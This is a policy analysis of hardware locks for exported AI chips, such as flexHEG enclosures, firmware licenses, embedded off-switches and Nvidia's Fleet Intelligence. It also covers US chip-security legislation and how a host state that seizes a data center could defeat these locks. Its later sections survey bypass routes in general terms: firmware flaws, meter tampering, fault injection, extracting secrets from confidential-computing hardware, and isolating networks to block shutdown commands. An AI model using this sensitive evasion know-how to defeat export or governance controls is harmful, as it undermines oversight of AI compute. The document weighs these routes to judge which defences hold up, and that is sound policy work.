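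A flexHEG device contains one or more AI chips, their memory and a guarantee processor, all inside a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chips and the outside world. It can inspect the data and instructions going in and out, and stop the chips if someone breaks a set of rules. These rules might limit the amount of computing in a training run or require a current operating license.

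The processor could also block the chip unless the operator installed a signed firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. After a seizure, this requirement would work like a three-month license.

The best position for the guarantee processor depends on how much data it can handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes per second with its memory, 900 gigabytes with neighboring GPUs and 128 gigabytes over the connection that leads to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take computing equal to about 11, 3 and 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity. A processor placed closer to the chip is harder to bypass, but encrypting the traffic there takes more computing.

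Petrie and Aarne favor the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data center, for a design that outsiders could add to existing machines. Cloud companies already install their own versions of this component. But GPUs in the same server or rack can exchange data without going through it, so a host might still be able to run smaller jobs if the lock were placed there. Petrie and Aarne also warn that an attacker could disconnect an added part more easily than one built into the accelerator, so the enclosure has to protect both the controller and the accelerator.

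*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a working gate of this general kind, built on a much smaller scale. The gate sits between an ordinary processor and an unmodified accelerator on a Zynq-7020, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A separate authority encrypts and signs each computing job. The gate starts the accelerator only after it has checked the whole job and confirmed that the approval is unused. In tests with a small language model, it released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or repeated.

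The gate added about ten microseconds per job, or around two milliseconds for the 210 jobs in one pass through the model. This is good evidence that hardware can withhold work from an accelerator without a redesign of the accelerator. But El-Hadedy was defending against faulty or hostile software and left physical attacks out of scope. Resetting the chip erases the gate's key and its record of past jobs, so the design depends on someone trustworthy controlling the reset, which would not be the case after a seizure.

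FlexHEG is at an earlier stage. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors an accelerator's power consumption, which could help check what the chip is doing but would not stop it. Ansari gives flexHEG the same rating as embedded off-switches and contrasts their weaknesses. An enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure. Nobody has published figures on how much a chip would slow down if all its data passed through a guarantee processor. Ansari suggests using enclosed processors for international agreements and adapting the performance counters already on GPUs for domestic regulation, where operators are more likely to cooperate.

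### Detecting a break-in

The enclosure's sensors must detect an attempt to open it before the attacker reaches anything important. A common method is to line the walls with a fine wire mesh and monitor its electrical properties, which change if someone drills through. O'Gara and colleagues describe another method, in which a small transmitter fills the enclosure with radio waves and a receiver detects changes in how they reflect. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden temperature changes. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. A host might hold the chips for longer than the battery lasts, so designers would have to decide whether a dead battery should disable them.

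When the device detects an intrusion, it erases its secret keys, including the one it uses to sign statements about itself. That prevents an attacker from impersonating the device, but the AI chip might still work if someone removed it and connected it to other equipment. To prevent this, the device has to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that release a damaging voltage into the chip and, as a more experimental option, a layer of nanothermite, a material that burns intensely when ignited. They also propose antifuses, tiny links that don't conduct until a high voltage permanently closes them. Closing thousands or millions of them throughout the chip would make it unusable. Engineers could add capacitors to existing boards, but antifuses have to be part of the chip's design.

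Petrie and colleagues suggest that governments could require a tamper response in case an untrusted jurisdiction seizes chips, and cite a provision of the short-lived US AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025. A simpler tamper response would erase the data a chip needs to start up.

A tamper response would do nothing by itself if soldiers took over a building and left the machines running, because nobody would have opened an enclosure. But if the exporter could also let the chips' licenses expire, the host would have to break into the enclosures to keep using them, and breaking in would destroy the chips. The designers keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody, including the exporter, can trigger it remotely.

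Destruction, unlike expiry, is permanent, so a false alarm during routine maintenance could ruin a legitimate customer's expensive accelerator. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare and suggest putting spare chips in larger enclosures, so that technicians would not have to open an enclosure after every failure. A larger enclosure is quicker to design, but it gives an attacker more surface to search for weaknesses and more chips if the attack succeeds.

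Heat also makes AI chips hard to enclose securely. IBM and Private Machines sell security processors in enclosures certified to the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140 standard, but an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, far more than conventional security hardware. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. Without such a barrier, air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure wall, and every opening is a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that transfers its heat at the wall.

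They think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures now on sale, though they can't say how much that would cost per device. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) raised a related concern about flexHEG, that existing protections are limited against an adversary with unlimited time to study and alter the hardware.

### Shared control instead of one exporter's lock

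A lock against seizure can be one-sided, with an American company or agency holding the key and the host accepting this as a condition of getting the chips. Petrie and colleagues have a more ambitious aim for FlexHEG, which is to let rival states prove to each other that they are keeping agreements about AI, without revealing their models or data. The guarantee processor would serve as the neutral inspector that governments could not otherwise find or agree on.

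Every party, including the country that receives the chips, would have to trust the hardware. The designs would be public, and experts from different countries could take apart sample chips to check that they matched the designs. In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad presented protection against covert surveillance as one of the aims. Some devices might only verify claims, without enforcing any rules. For devices that did enforce rules, the chip's owner, one government or a group of governments could have the power to change them.

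Petrie and Aarne describe updates that take effect only when a minimum number of parties sign them. Suppose the United States, the UAE and a third country each held a key, and a license needed two signatures. The UAE could not renew the licenses on seized chips by itself, nor could the United States shut down Emirati chips by itself. That might make the lock easier for a host to accept, but protection against seizure would depend on the third country's decision.

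FlexHEG could also include a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of uses that no authority can revoke, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. Under it, chips with expired licenses might still run in small clusters or run approved models. As with a lock that only slows expired chips, a host that seized the chips could keep using them in these ways indefinitely. The designers also could not reliably fix any loophole in the baseline.

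### Which designs could reach chips already abroad

Nobody can add circuits to a finished chip, so embedded off-switches and any version of flexHEG built into the chip itself need a new generation of accelerators. Firmware and parts fitted around the chip could be added to hardware that is already in place.

| Design | Could it reach chips already abroad? | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| License check in firmware | Yes, if the chip has the right security features | Within a year, according to Petrie's 2024 paper |
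| Tamper-evident enclosure | Yes, as a retrofit | 1 to 3 years (Petrie and Aarne) |
| FlexHEG through firmware or added parts | Yes, if integration proves straightforward | 2 to 4 years (Petrie and Aarne) |
| FlexHEG built into accelerators | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips (Petrie and Aarne) |
| CNAS's hardened security module | No | 18 months to 4 years, then 4 more for wide use (Ansari, citing CNAS) |
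| Embedded off-switches | No | "Years", with no specific figure (Petrie) |

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years combines two periods. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding the hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They then use Epoch AI's figures on Nvidia chips to calculate that the previous generation would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had begun work in December 2026, the process would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if growth in computing power slowed, because older chips would keep their share of the total for longer.

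The first period matters more for seizure, since a built-in lock provides whatever protection it offers from the day the chip arrives, even if the host hasn't replaced its older machines. But any unlocked chips the host already holds remain worth taking, even after they are too old for frontier development, because they can still run existing models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise predicts that chips without such controls will stay in use for a substantial period after new ones include them.

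Retrofits look faster, but they require technicians to open servers in the host country, install the parts and reseal the servers. As with a firmware update, they would have to do this before any dispute. Petrie and Aarne proposed a research program costing $10 million to $100 million and hoped to have flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. Ansari's April 2026 rating suggests that it cannot be ready by then. The enclosure with the shortest estimate only records tampering, which is of little use once a host has shut out the inspectors.

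It is too late to build locks into the circuits of the Nvidia chips now going into data centers in the Gulf. Only a firmware update or a retrofit could add a lock to those chips.

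## Remote shutdown, location checks and current US rules

Nvidia might be able to add a firmware lock to chips already in the Gulf. The software it has released for them, Fleet Intelligence, reports which GPUs a customer has, how they are running and roughly where they are, but it cannot shut them down. No US rule in force in December 2026 appears to require a lock on exported AI chips, and the chip-tracking bill that Congress is close to passing targets smuggling.

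### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could estimate where its chips were, and Nvidia announced the tool that month. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), the tool became generally available in May 2026 and is free to operators of data-center GPUs from the Hopper, Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, and Blackwell includes the GB300s that Humain and G42 may buy.

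The operator installs a small program, called an agent, which runs on each server and not inside the GPU. It reads each GPU's workload, power draw, temperature and memory errors, as well as the state of the links between GPUs, and sends the readings to a service in Nvidia's cloud. Operators get alerts about failing hardware and reports on idle GPUs. Two companies that rent out GPUs, Lambda and IREN, used the software before its general release, and Lambda praised it for catching faults early. Much of this is ordinary maintenance, so customers have a reason unrelated to export controls to install the software.

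Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation. Nvidia's attestation service checks the GPU's signature against Nvidia's certificates, then compares the signed statement with the values that approved firmware should produce.

Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that operators can see what it collects. Anyone could therefore modify the agent to report false temperatures, but not to forge a GPU's signature. In May 2026 attestation worked only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so for an H100 or H200 Nvidia had to rely on the agent's unverified reports.

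An Nvidia official told Reuters that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can.

The Fleet Intelligence agent sends data from the chip to Nvidia. Converge Digest describes it as read-only, meaning it doesn't change the server's configuration, and it gives Nvidia no way to switch a GPU off. If an operator deletes the agent, the reports stop but the GPUs keep computing. To use Fleet Intelligence to disable GPUs, Nvidia would have to change their firmware so that they wouldn't run without a valid reply from outside.

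On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the Fleet Intelligence tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", companies outside the United States whose main business is renting out GPUs. The tool had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. These customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips during audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls. NVIDIA will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery.

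The announcement came just before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress about chips reaching China. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's view that the announcement was a shift from the company's earlier opposition to tighter controls. In his written testimony of 3 December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang likewise presented Fleet Intelligence as a tool to detect and prevent smuggling.

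Nvidia said the tool covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about three times as many as Humain and G42 may each buy under the November 2025 approvals, but a small fraction of the millions Nvidia sells in a year. The new requirement will raise the number, but it is hard to tell by how much because the announcement didn't define "neocloud", set a starting date or explain what would happen to a provider that refused.

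Humain probably falls under the requirement, since it plans to host an American customer. A UAE ministry that bought chips for its own use probably would not. G42 might no longer count as a non-US provider if it becomes a US company to keep its privileges under the July 2026 rule.

### Finding a chip from its reply times

A well-designed location check measures the time that a signed reply takes to arrive:

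1. A server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its private key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.

Light in a vacuum covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, but in the glass of an optical fiber it covers only about 200. Suppose a server in Dubai gets its reply after two milliseconds. The signal had to travel out and back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the total distance:

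maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × 2 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 200 km

Abu Dhabi is about 120 kilometers from Dubai, so a chip there could easily pass this test. A chip in Shanghai, more than 6,000 kilometers away, would need at least 60 milliseconds to reply.

Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, network equipment holds messages up, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A smuggler can add more delay but can't make light travel faster. A radio link is a partial exception because it carries signals through air at nearly the vacuum speed of light, which is faster than light travels through fiber. A cautious verifier would therefore use 300 kilometers per millisecond, which puts the chip in this example within 300 kilometers instead of 200.

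A location check is precise only if a trusted server is nearby. If the closest one is 1,000 kilometers away, even a reply with no extra delay takes ten milliseconds and shows only that the chip is somewhere within 1,000 kilometers. Even a 200-kilometer circle around Dubai includes part of Oman and a strip of the Iranian coast, so the check may not show which country the chip is in. A second server can help, because the chip has to be where the two circles overlap.

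This precision is often enough to detect smuggling. Suppose an exporter sells chips to a data center in Kuala Lumpur and the buyer secretly moves them to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. A signal sent through fiber from a server in Kuala Lumpur would then take at least 25 milliseconds to reach the chips and return. The buyer could disconnect the chips instead, but if several hundred chips suddenly stopped responding, that would be a good reason to send an inspector.

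The check fails if the smuggler extracts a chip's private key, because a small computer left in Kuala Lumpur could then sign the replies. It also fails if the server times the software agent's reply instead of the GPU's, because a copy of the agent can run anywhere. Nvidia's announcement doesn't specify which reply Fleet Intelligence times.

If the UAE seized a data center in Abu Dhabi and left everything plugged in, the chips would still pass every check. Their replies would reach Dubai in two milliseconds with the right signatures, and their firmware would match Nvidia's list.

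The monitoring data might reveal a seizure, though the owner would probably already have heard from its own staff. A sudden change in workload would suggest that a new operator had taken over, and if the host disconnected the site, all 35,000 GPUs would stop reporting at once. A record of every seized chip's identity would be more useful. It could support an insurance or legal claim, help investigators recognize the chips if they appeared in another country, and let Nvidia refuse to repair them. Neither the data nor the record would stop the host from using the chips on site.

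### What a shutdown command would add

A remote shutdown would let the exporter act on such information. The command could be a short message containing the chip's device ID, an instruction to stop and a signature. The chip would check the signature, confirm that the message was new and halt. It would also have to record the shutdown in memory that the host couldn't alter, or the host could revive the chip by turning it off and on again.

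Deciding to shut down a whole site remotely would take much longer than the seconds needed to send the command, because someone has to establish that a seizure is under way and accept the consequences of switching off a foreign country's data center. The host government also chooses when to seize the site, so it can disconnect the building from the network before its police enter.

The host could block a shutdown command without giving up the internet. Its engineers could block messages from Nvidia's servers and let other traffic through. If the exporter sent the command by another route, they could isolate the GPU servers completely and bring in data and software through a machine they had inspected. This would be inconvenient, and they would have to stay vigilant indefinitely, because a single careless connection might let the command through months later. Still, governments already run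 classified networks this way.

A government planning a seizure will have read about the remote shutdown command. The command would work better against someone less prepared, such as a local business partner who took over a site in a commercial dispute and left the network running.

The usual remedy is to make the chip run only while it receives regular messages telling it to continue, rather than run until it receives an order to stop. If a message comes every hour and the chip tolerates 24 missed messages, a host that cuts the cable gets one more day of computing.

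A chip that shuts down unless it receives a daily message is in effect running on a one-day operating license, with the same risk of outages for honest customers. Remote shutdown therefore adds little to what licensing already offers against a host government.

### The rules in force

Current US rules restrict who may receive chips and how recipients may use them, but do not build those limits into the hardware. The newest, the Commerce Department's remote access rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to TechPowerUp, it requires an export license to ship advanced accelerators to a data center anywhere that supplies large amounts of computing to companies from countries that may not buy the chips. This closes a gap that let a Chinese company rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import.

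A host that seized chips might well break this rule or the terms of an export license, for example by letting a Chinese company use them. The United States could respond by refusing further export licenses. That might be a serious penalty for a country that wants the next generation of chips, but the seized chips would keep running.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress came closest to requiring a lock on chips in May 2025, as it began work on chip tracking. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips after their sale and keep them from booting up unless they were properly licensed under export controls. Later that month, he joined members of both parties in introducing the Chip Security Act, which kept the tracking but left out the boot-up requirement.

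| Version | What it would require | Deadline for the rule | Would chips stop working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster's plan, May 2025 | Location tracking, and a block on starting unlicensed chips | Six months | Yes |
| Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Location verification on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | No, but a study would consider it |
| House committee version, March 2026 | A mechanism to detect diversion, from a menu that includes inspections | One year after enactment | No |
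| Version for the defense bill, as reported in December 2026 | Location tracking or inventory monitoring | Not yet public | No sign of it |

Foster's first plan would have locked chips through a check at boot-up, which does nothing to a chip that is already running. A host country that seized the chips would therefore have an incentive never to turn the machines off, and would lose them gradually as crashes and repairs forced restarts. If 1 percent of the servers needed a restart each day, half would be out of action after about ten weeks. The plan also tied the check to export controls, so a chip that the UAE government had lawfully bought without needing an export license, as the July 2026 rule now allows, would have had no license to check.

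As introduced, the bill directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Companies with export licenses would have to report credible information that a chip had been moved, transferred to a different user or tampered with. A seizure could trigger that duty, although it would probably already be known by the time a company reported it.

The introduced text came closest to a lock by ordering a study of further security mechanisms, including ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function. Such changes could range from slowing a chip down to disabling it. If the study supported additional mechanisms, Commerce could have required them later, but it would not have been obliged to adopt a lock.

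The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's main provisions. A "chip security mechanism" may use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the definition lists about four options, including ping-based location checks and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site. Commerce chooses, and one option is enough. A company could therefore comply without new technology in the chip if Commerce accepted manual counts of servers.

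Any mechanism used under the bill must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern". This duty does not require the chip to stop working. It is also poorly suited to seizure, because a chip seized in Abu Dhabi is still at its approved destination, and the UAE is not the kind of country the bill targets. An auditor who got into the building would find every chip present.

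The provision also limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. This protects manufacturers from having to invent new techniques, and it seems to exclude embedded off-switches and most forms of flexHEG, which are still research projects.

The requirement applies to chips that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover chips that reached the Gulf before the rule took effect, unless they later changed hands. Under US export regulations, a transfer within a country includes a change of user, so a seizure might itself count as one. The new user would then have to fit a security mechanism to the chips, but would be unlikely to comply.

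Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, criticizes the bill as a defense against smuggling. Rehman argues that "periodic" audits give the operator time to hide what it is doing, so inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice. CNAS's Malaysian example, in which a smuggler set up servers for inspectors and shipped the servers to China afterward, supports this point. Rehman also objects to the longer deadlines and assumes that they result from industry lobbying. Both problems would be worth fixing, but neither surprise nor scheduled inspections would recover a seized data center.

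### The industry's objections and Nvidia's private answer

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster recalled that in technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives responded to the proposed measures with "yeah, of course we can do this." He described the discussions to MIT Technology Review in an interview on 12 November 2026, which Newsroom America summarized in *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never confirmed this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about Foster's account.

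Foster was a cosponsor arguing for his own bill, so his recollection alone is modest evidence. Nvidia's announcement 18 days later makes it much easier to believe, because a company is unlikely to impose a location tool on its foreign customers if it thinks the tool can't work.

The association may still have had a point about the rest of the industry. Some of its members have nothing like Fleet Intelligence, and as of May even Nvidia could offer signed identities only on its two newest generations. Whether a check is feasible also depends on what it has to withstand. Reporting the location of an honest customer's GPU is fairly easy, but it is much harder to get a true answer from someone who has taken the server apart. Foster was describing the bill's anti-smuggling measures, not a lock that could withstand attack in a host government's laboratory.

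### Its place in the defense bill

The act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July on a move to add three export-control measures to the bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) describes how, by mid-October, the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another. Negotiators then had to agree on one text.

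A scandal helped advance the chip measures. US authorities suspected that a businesswoman Huang had an affair with was spying for China, and her company was under investigation for breaching export controls. On 12 November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said consensus was growing for limits on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

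The last approval came on 3 December from Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) lists the three bills that negotiators agreed to include. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block export licenses for other sales of advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

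The final text was still unpublished on 4 December but, according to reports, was expected within days. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, in an Arabic report on the chip bills (2026), cited people familiar with the matter who said the three measures had changed only slightly. If so, a requirement to disable chips would be surprising. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, described the aim as having every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

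The measures had made it through the reconciling of the House and Senate versions of the defense bill, when the White House usually presses for last changes, but both houses still had to pass the bill. If the act became law in December 2026 with the House committee's one-year deadline, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Many of the chips that Humain and G42 may buy could be in place by then.

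### Foster's operating-license plan

In the same November interview, Foster said he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year, reviving the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act had dropped. The bill would require licenses to operate advanced GPUs, and a license would have to be verified before a chip could connect. Of the measures pending or planned in Congress, this one comes closest to locking the chips. The bill has no text yet, and whether it would have any effect on a seizure will depend on a few details.

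The first is what Foster means by a license. It could be a legal permission that the owner holds, like a license to run a power plant, which a cloud company or network would check before accepting the chip. A host that had seized its own data center could ignore that. Or it could be a technical operating license, a signed message the chip needs to run. Foster's original idea of blocking boot-up suggests the second, but Newsroom America's summary fits either.

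The effect of the check also depends on what it controls. If it controlled internet access, a seized data center could still work offline. If it controlled the links between GPUs, the host could still run smaller jobs. Only a check that controlled computation itself would make the hardware useless.

Finally, Foster's bill would have to make licenses expire and chips stop working if renewal failed. A chip that needs permission only once, when it first comes online, would already have it when it was seized. Requiring renewal would expose honest customers to outages that the location bill avoids. The semiconductor association objected even to tracking, and a bill that could stop its members' products abroad would probably meet stronger resistance.

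## What a host holding the chips could do

If Foster's bill became law and made chips depend on expiring operating licenses, a host that seized the chips would have a strong reason to break the lock. Nobody has built a complete lock of this kind for an AI accelerator, so the evidence on whether a host could break one comes mainly from the weaknesses that designers list in their own proposals and from recent attacks on other security features in data-center hardware.

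CNAS sorted attackers by how much they will spend and whether they mind being caught, and O'Gara and colleagues adopted this scheme. A covert attacker may spend heavily but wants to avoid discovery, while an open attacker spends very heavily and doesn't care who knows. A host that has sent police into a data center is an open attacker, so defenses that rely on fear of discovery, such as tamper-evident seals, won't deter it.

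Most designers have assumed a more cautious opponent. Ansari argues that locks need only leave evidence when a state tampers with them, much as international nuclear inspectors look for signs of cheating. That standard suits a treaty whose members want to appear compliant, but not a seizure. Petrie and Aarne offer the published threat model closest to a seizure, in which a country openly breaks a treaty. The country might assign thousands of experts to find flaws, then set up a process to exploit them across all its accelerators.

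### Reusable and per-chip bypasses

The damage from a bypass depends on how much of the work the host has to repeat:

total work = work to find the bypass + (number of chips × work per chip)

A reusable bypass, such as a flaw in firmware that every chip runs, only has to be found once. Suppose 200 researchers each spend a year, or 2,000 hours, finding the flaw. That is 400,000 hours in total, or four hours per chip if the host has 100,000 chips. Unlocking another 100,000 would then take almost no extra work. The host could also give the method to other governments, which could weaken the lock in every country that has the same chip model.

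With a per-chip bypass, technicians have to repeat the work on each chip. If each chip takes 40 hours, 100,000 chips take 4 million hours, or a year's work for 2,000 people, even if every attempt succeeds. The table also shows what would remain if 30 percent of attempts ruined the chip. The 40 hours and the 30 percent are illustrative, since nobody has published real figures.

| Chips seized | Technician-hours | People needed to finish in a year | Working chips after failures |
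|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 20 | 700 |
| 35,000 | 1.4 million | 700 | 24,500 |
| 100,000 | 4 million | 2,000 | 70,000 |

Wages might not deter a government. At $100 an hour, 40 hours of work per chip would cost $4,000, while Epoch AI's estimate for the first two OpenAI buildings in Abu Dhabi works out to more than $100,000 per GPU, buildings included, assuming 3 kilowatts per GPU. Skilled people and laboratory equipment would probably be harder to find than money. If each chip also needed ten hours on a specialized machine, one machine running around the clock could process about 880 chips a year, so the host would need about 114 machines to process 100,000 in a year.

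Two thousand technicians would still finish about 2,000 chips in the first week, which is too few to train a leading model but enough to run many existing ones. Having to bypass each chip separately therefore limits how much computing the host gets but doesn't deny it access altogether. Petrie and Aarne likewise note that the number of devices an attacker must compromise depends on its aim. Stealing data might require breaking into only one device, while escaping a licensing system might require altering thousands or millions.

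Many attacks combine research that is done once with labor that is repeated for each chip. A laboratory might spend a year learning how to remove a lock and then write instructions that less skilled technicians could follow. Practice would probably reduce the hours they spent on each chip.

### Replacing or exploiting firmware

As long as secure boot works, the host can't install its own firmware. It can still look for a bug in the maker's signed firmware, which the chip already runs. Such a bug is the most likely source of a reusable bypass, because every chip of the same model can run identical code.

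The firmware lock in Petrie's 2024 design is the most exposed to attack. Petrie recommended that auditors and researchers independent of the chipmakers try to break it before release, because a maker also wants to keep costs down and avoid disrupting its customers. CNAS's security module and the flexHEG guarantee processor would run code too, but the guarantee processor would be much smaller and simpler than an accelerator, so reviewers could check it more thoroughly. Its public design would help a host look for mistakes, but would also let others find and correct them before any chips were sold.

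Embedded off-switches resist this kind of attack best because their security blocks are fixed circuits with no firmware to replace. But this also means that no update can correct a mistake in the circuit.

Nvidia may already have made such mistakes less likely. Petrie and Aarne report that it appears to have used formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, for security code on the small processors inside its GPUs. Formal verification can rule out whole categories of error, but only within what the specification covers, and it usually assumes that the hardware executes each instruction correctly.

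A flaw in secure boot would undermine every protection that relies on it. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes monitors inside AI chips to detect attempts to corrupt the model running on the chip. If an attacker exploits secure boot and takes over the trusted firmware, the monitors offer no more protection than the underlying chip. A license check in firmware would have the same weakness.

### Deceiving the clock or counter

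The host could try to make each license last longer by tampering with the chip's usage meter, rather than removing the license check. If the meter recorded only a tenth of the chip's work, a 30-day license would allow 300 days at full load. Petrie's 2024 paper calls meter tampering difficult to prevent in general. It also considers an attacker who disables the mechanism for halting the chip.

A bug in the code that reads the meter could give the host a bypass it can reuse on other chips, whereas physical changes to the meter would have to be repeated on each chip. Ansari considers the performance counters on existing GPUs the weakest basis for a lock, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. A flexHEG device would keep its meter and clock inside the enclosure, so the host would have to get past the sensors to reach them.

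In an embedded off-switch, each block keeps its own count, so defeating one gains the host very little. But Petrie warns that the host could instead rewrite its programs to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls. Because this workaround would be in software, it would be reusable and leave all 10,000 blocks intact. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout before manufacture to make sure that every route for data or calculation passes through several blocks.

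### Disturbing or reading the hardware

A host might defeat the firmware lock by disturbing the chip during secure boot. The disturbance doesn't permanently change the chip, though, so the host might have to repeat it on every chip after every restart, which would be a serious burden in a large cluster. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, according to figures that Petrie and Aarne cite. Not every interruption requires restarting the chips, but an unreliable bypass would make such a cluster even less reliable.

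With embedded off-switches, an attacker would have to disrupt thousands of separate circuits. Petrie suggests having the circuits run their checks at random times, so that one disturbance can't affect them all, and reset their allowances if they detect interference.

Ansari doubts that such protection would fit within Petrie's 40,000 transistors per block, because similar defenses take up so much space in smart cards and payment terminals. Part of this objection concerns measures to keep secrets from leaking, which matter less in Petrie's main design because its blocks store none. Protection against disturbance would still take space. Even if it made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would occupy about 5 percent of an H100's transistors. A manufacturer would notice the loss of that space but could reduce it by using fewer blocks.

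Attackers can also try to read secrets from a chip. If many chips share a secret, an attacker who steals it can reuse it to bypass the others, so designers try to give each chip or block its own. Forzani's kill switch and some of Petrie's alternative blocks depend on stored secrets. The firmware lock and flexHEG also use private keys for attestation.

False attestations signed with a stolen key would be of little use to a host after an open seizure, because the issuer would already know about the seizure and could refuse to renew the licenses. They would be more useful before a seizure, when an operator secretly working with the host could stockpile unused licenses by falsely reporting that its chips had used them.

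### What attacks on confidential computing imply

Confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data from the company that runs the server. The processor keeps the data encrypted in memory and uses attestation to show that the protection is on. Nvidia offers a version for its GPUs, and several AI governance proposals would build on the same features.

In 2025, researchers published practical attacks, including TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that used physical access to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD servers. That October, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. But the equipment was inexpensive, and SC Media reported that attackers could also use the stolen attestation keys to undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs.

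Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a complete repair, because that would require changes to the processors. The paper proposes checking who runs a machine as well as what the machine reports about itself. Each organization would sign a certificate for every processor it manages, and outsiders would trust only processors in well-guarded buildings.

That would help a bank that wanted to be sure its data was in a reputable data center. It would fail in a seizure, because the host would hold both the well-guarded building and the certified processors. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines. The owner could revoke the certificates, which would warn outsiders not to send the machines any data, but the processors would keep working for the host.

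Chipmakers acknowledge this limit. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks were out of scope. It gave a similar answer to another group of researchers in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated that its own technology was not meant to prevent such attacks. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, the security model assumes that whoever physically hosts the hardware will not attack the silicon. That assumption fails after a seizure, because the host is then the attacker.

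A maker that calls an attack "out of scope" promises no protection against it, but may still fix a problem when the fix is easy. In December 2025, AMD released updates for a firmware flaw that attackers could exploit only with physical access, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

Nvidia's position seems similar. Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. RAND's 2024 report, which Ansari quotes, found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Outsiders can check only part of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to work out how the system operates from scattered and incomplete information, because only one component, a piece of driver software, was open source.

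These attacks are strong evidence that a state could extract at least some secrets from today's data-center hardware. They are weaker evidence that it could unlock an accelerator, because the key used to check licenses is public. The research is therefore most damaging to designs that rely on attestation or stored secrets, and it supports choosing designs that keep no secrets on the chip.

### Altering the circuit

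A well-equipped laboratory can physically change a finished chip, for instance to disconnect a lock or make it always report a valid license. The work is slow and delicate and must be repeated on each chip. Locks that depend on one component, such as CNAS's security module or the guarantee processor, are the most vulnerable once an attacker has reached that component. FlexHEG's enclosure is meant to destroy the chip before anyone can alter it.

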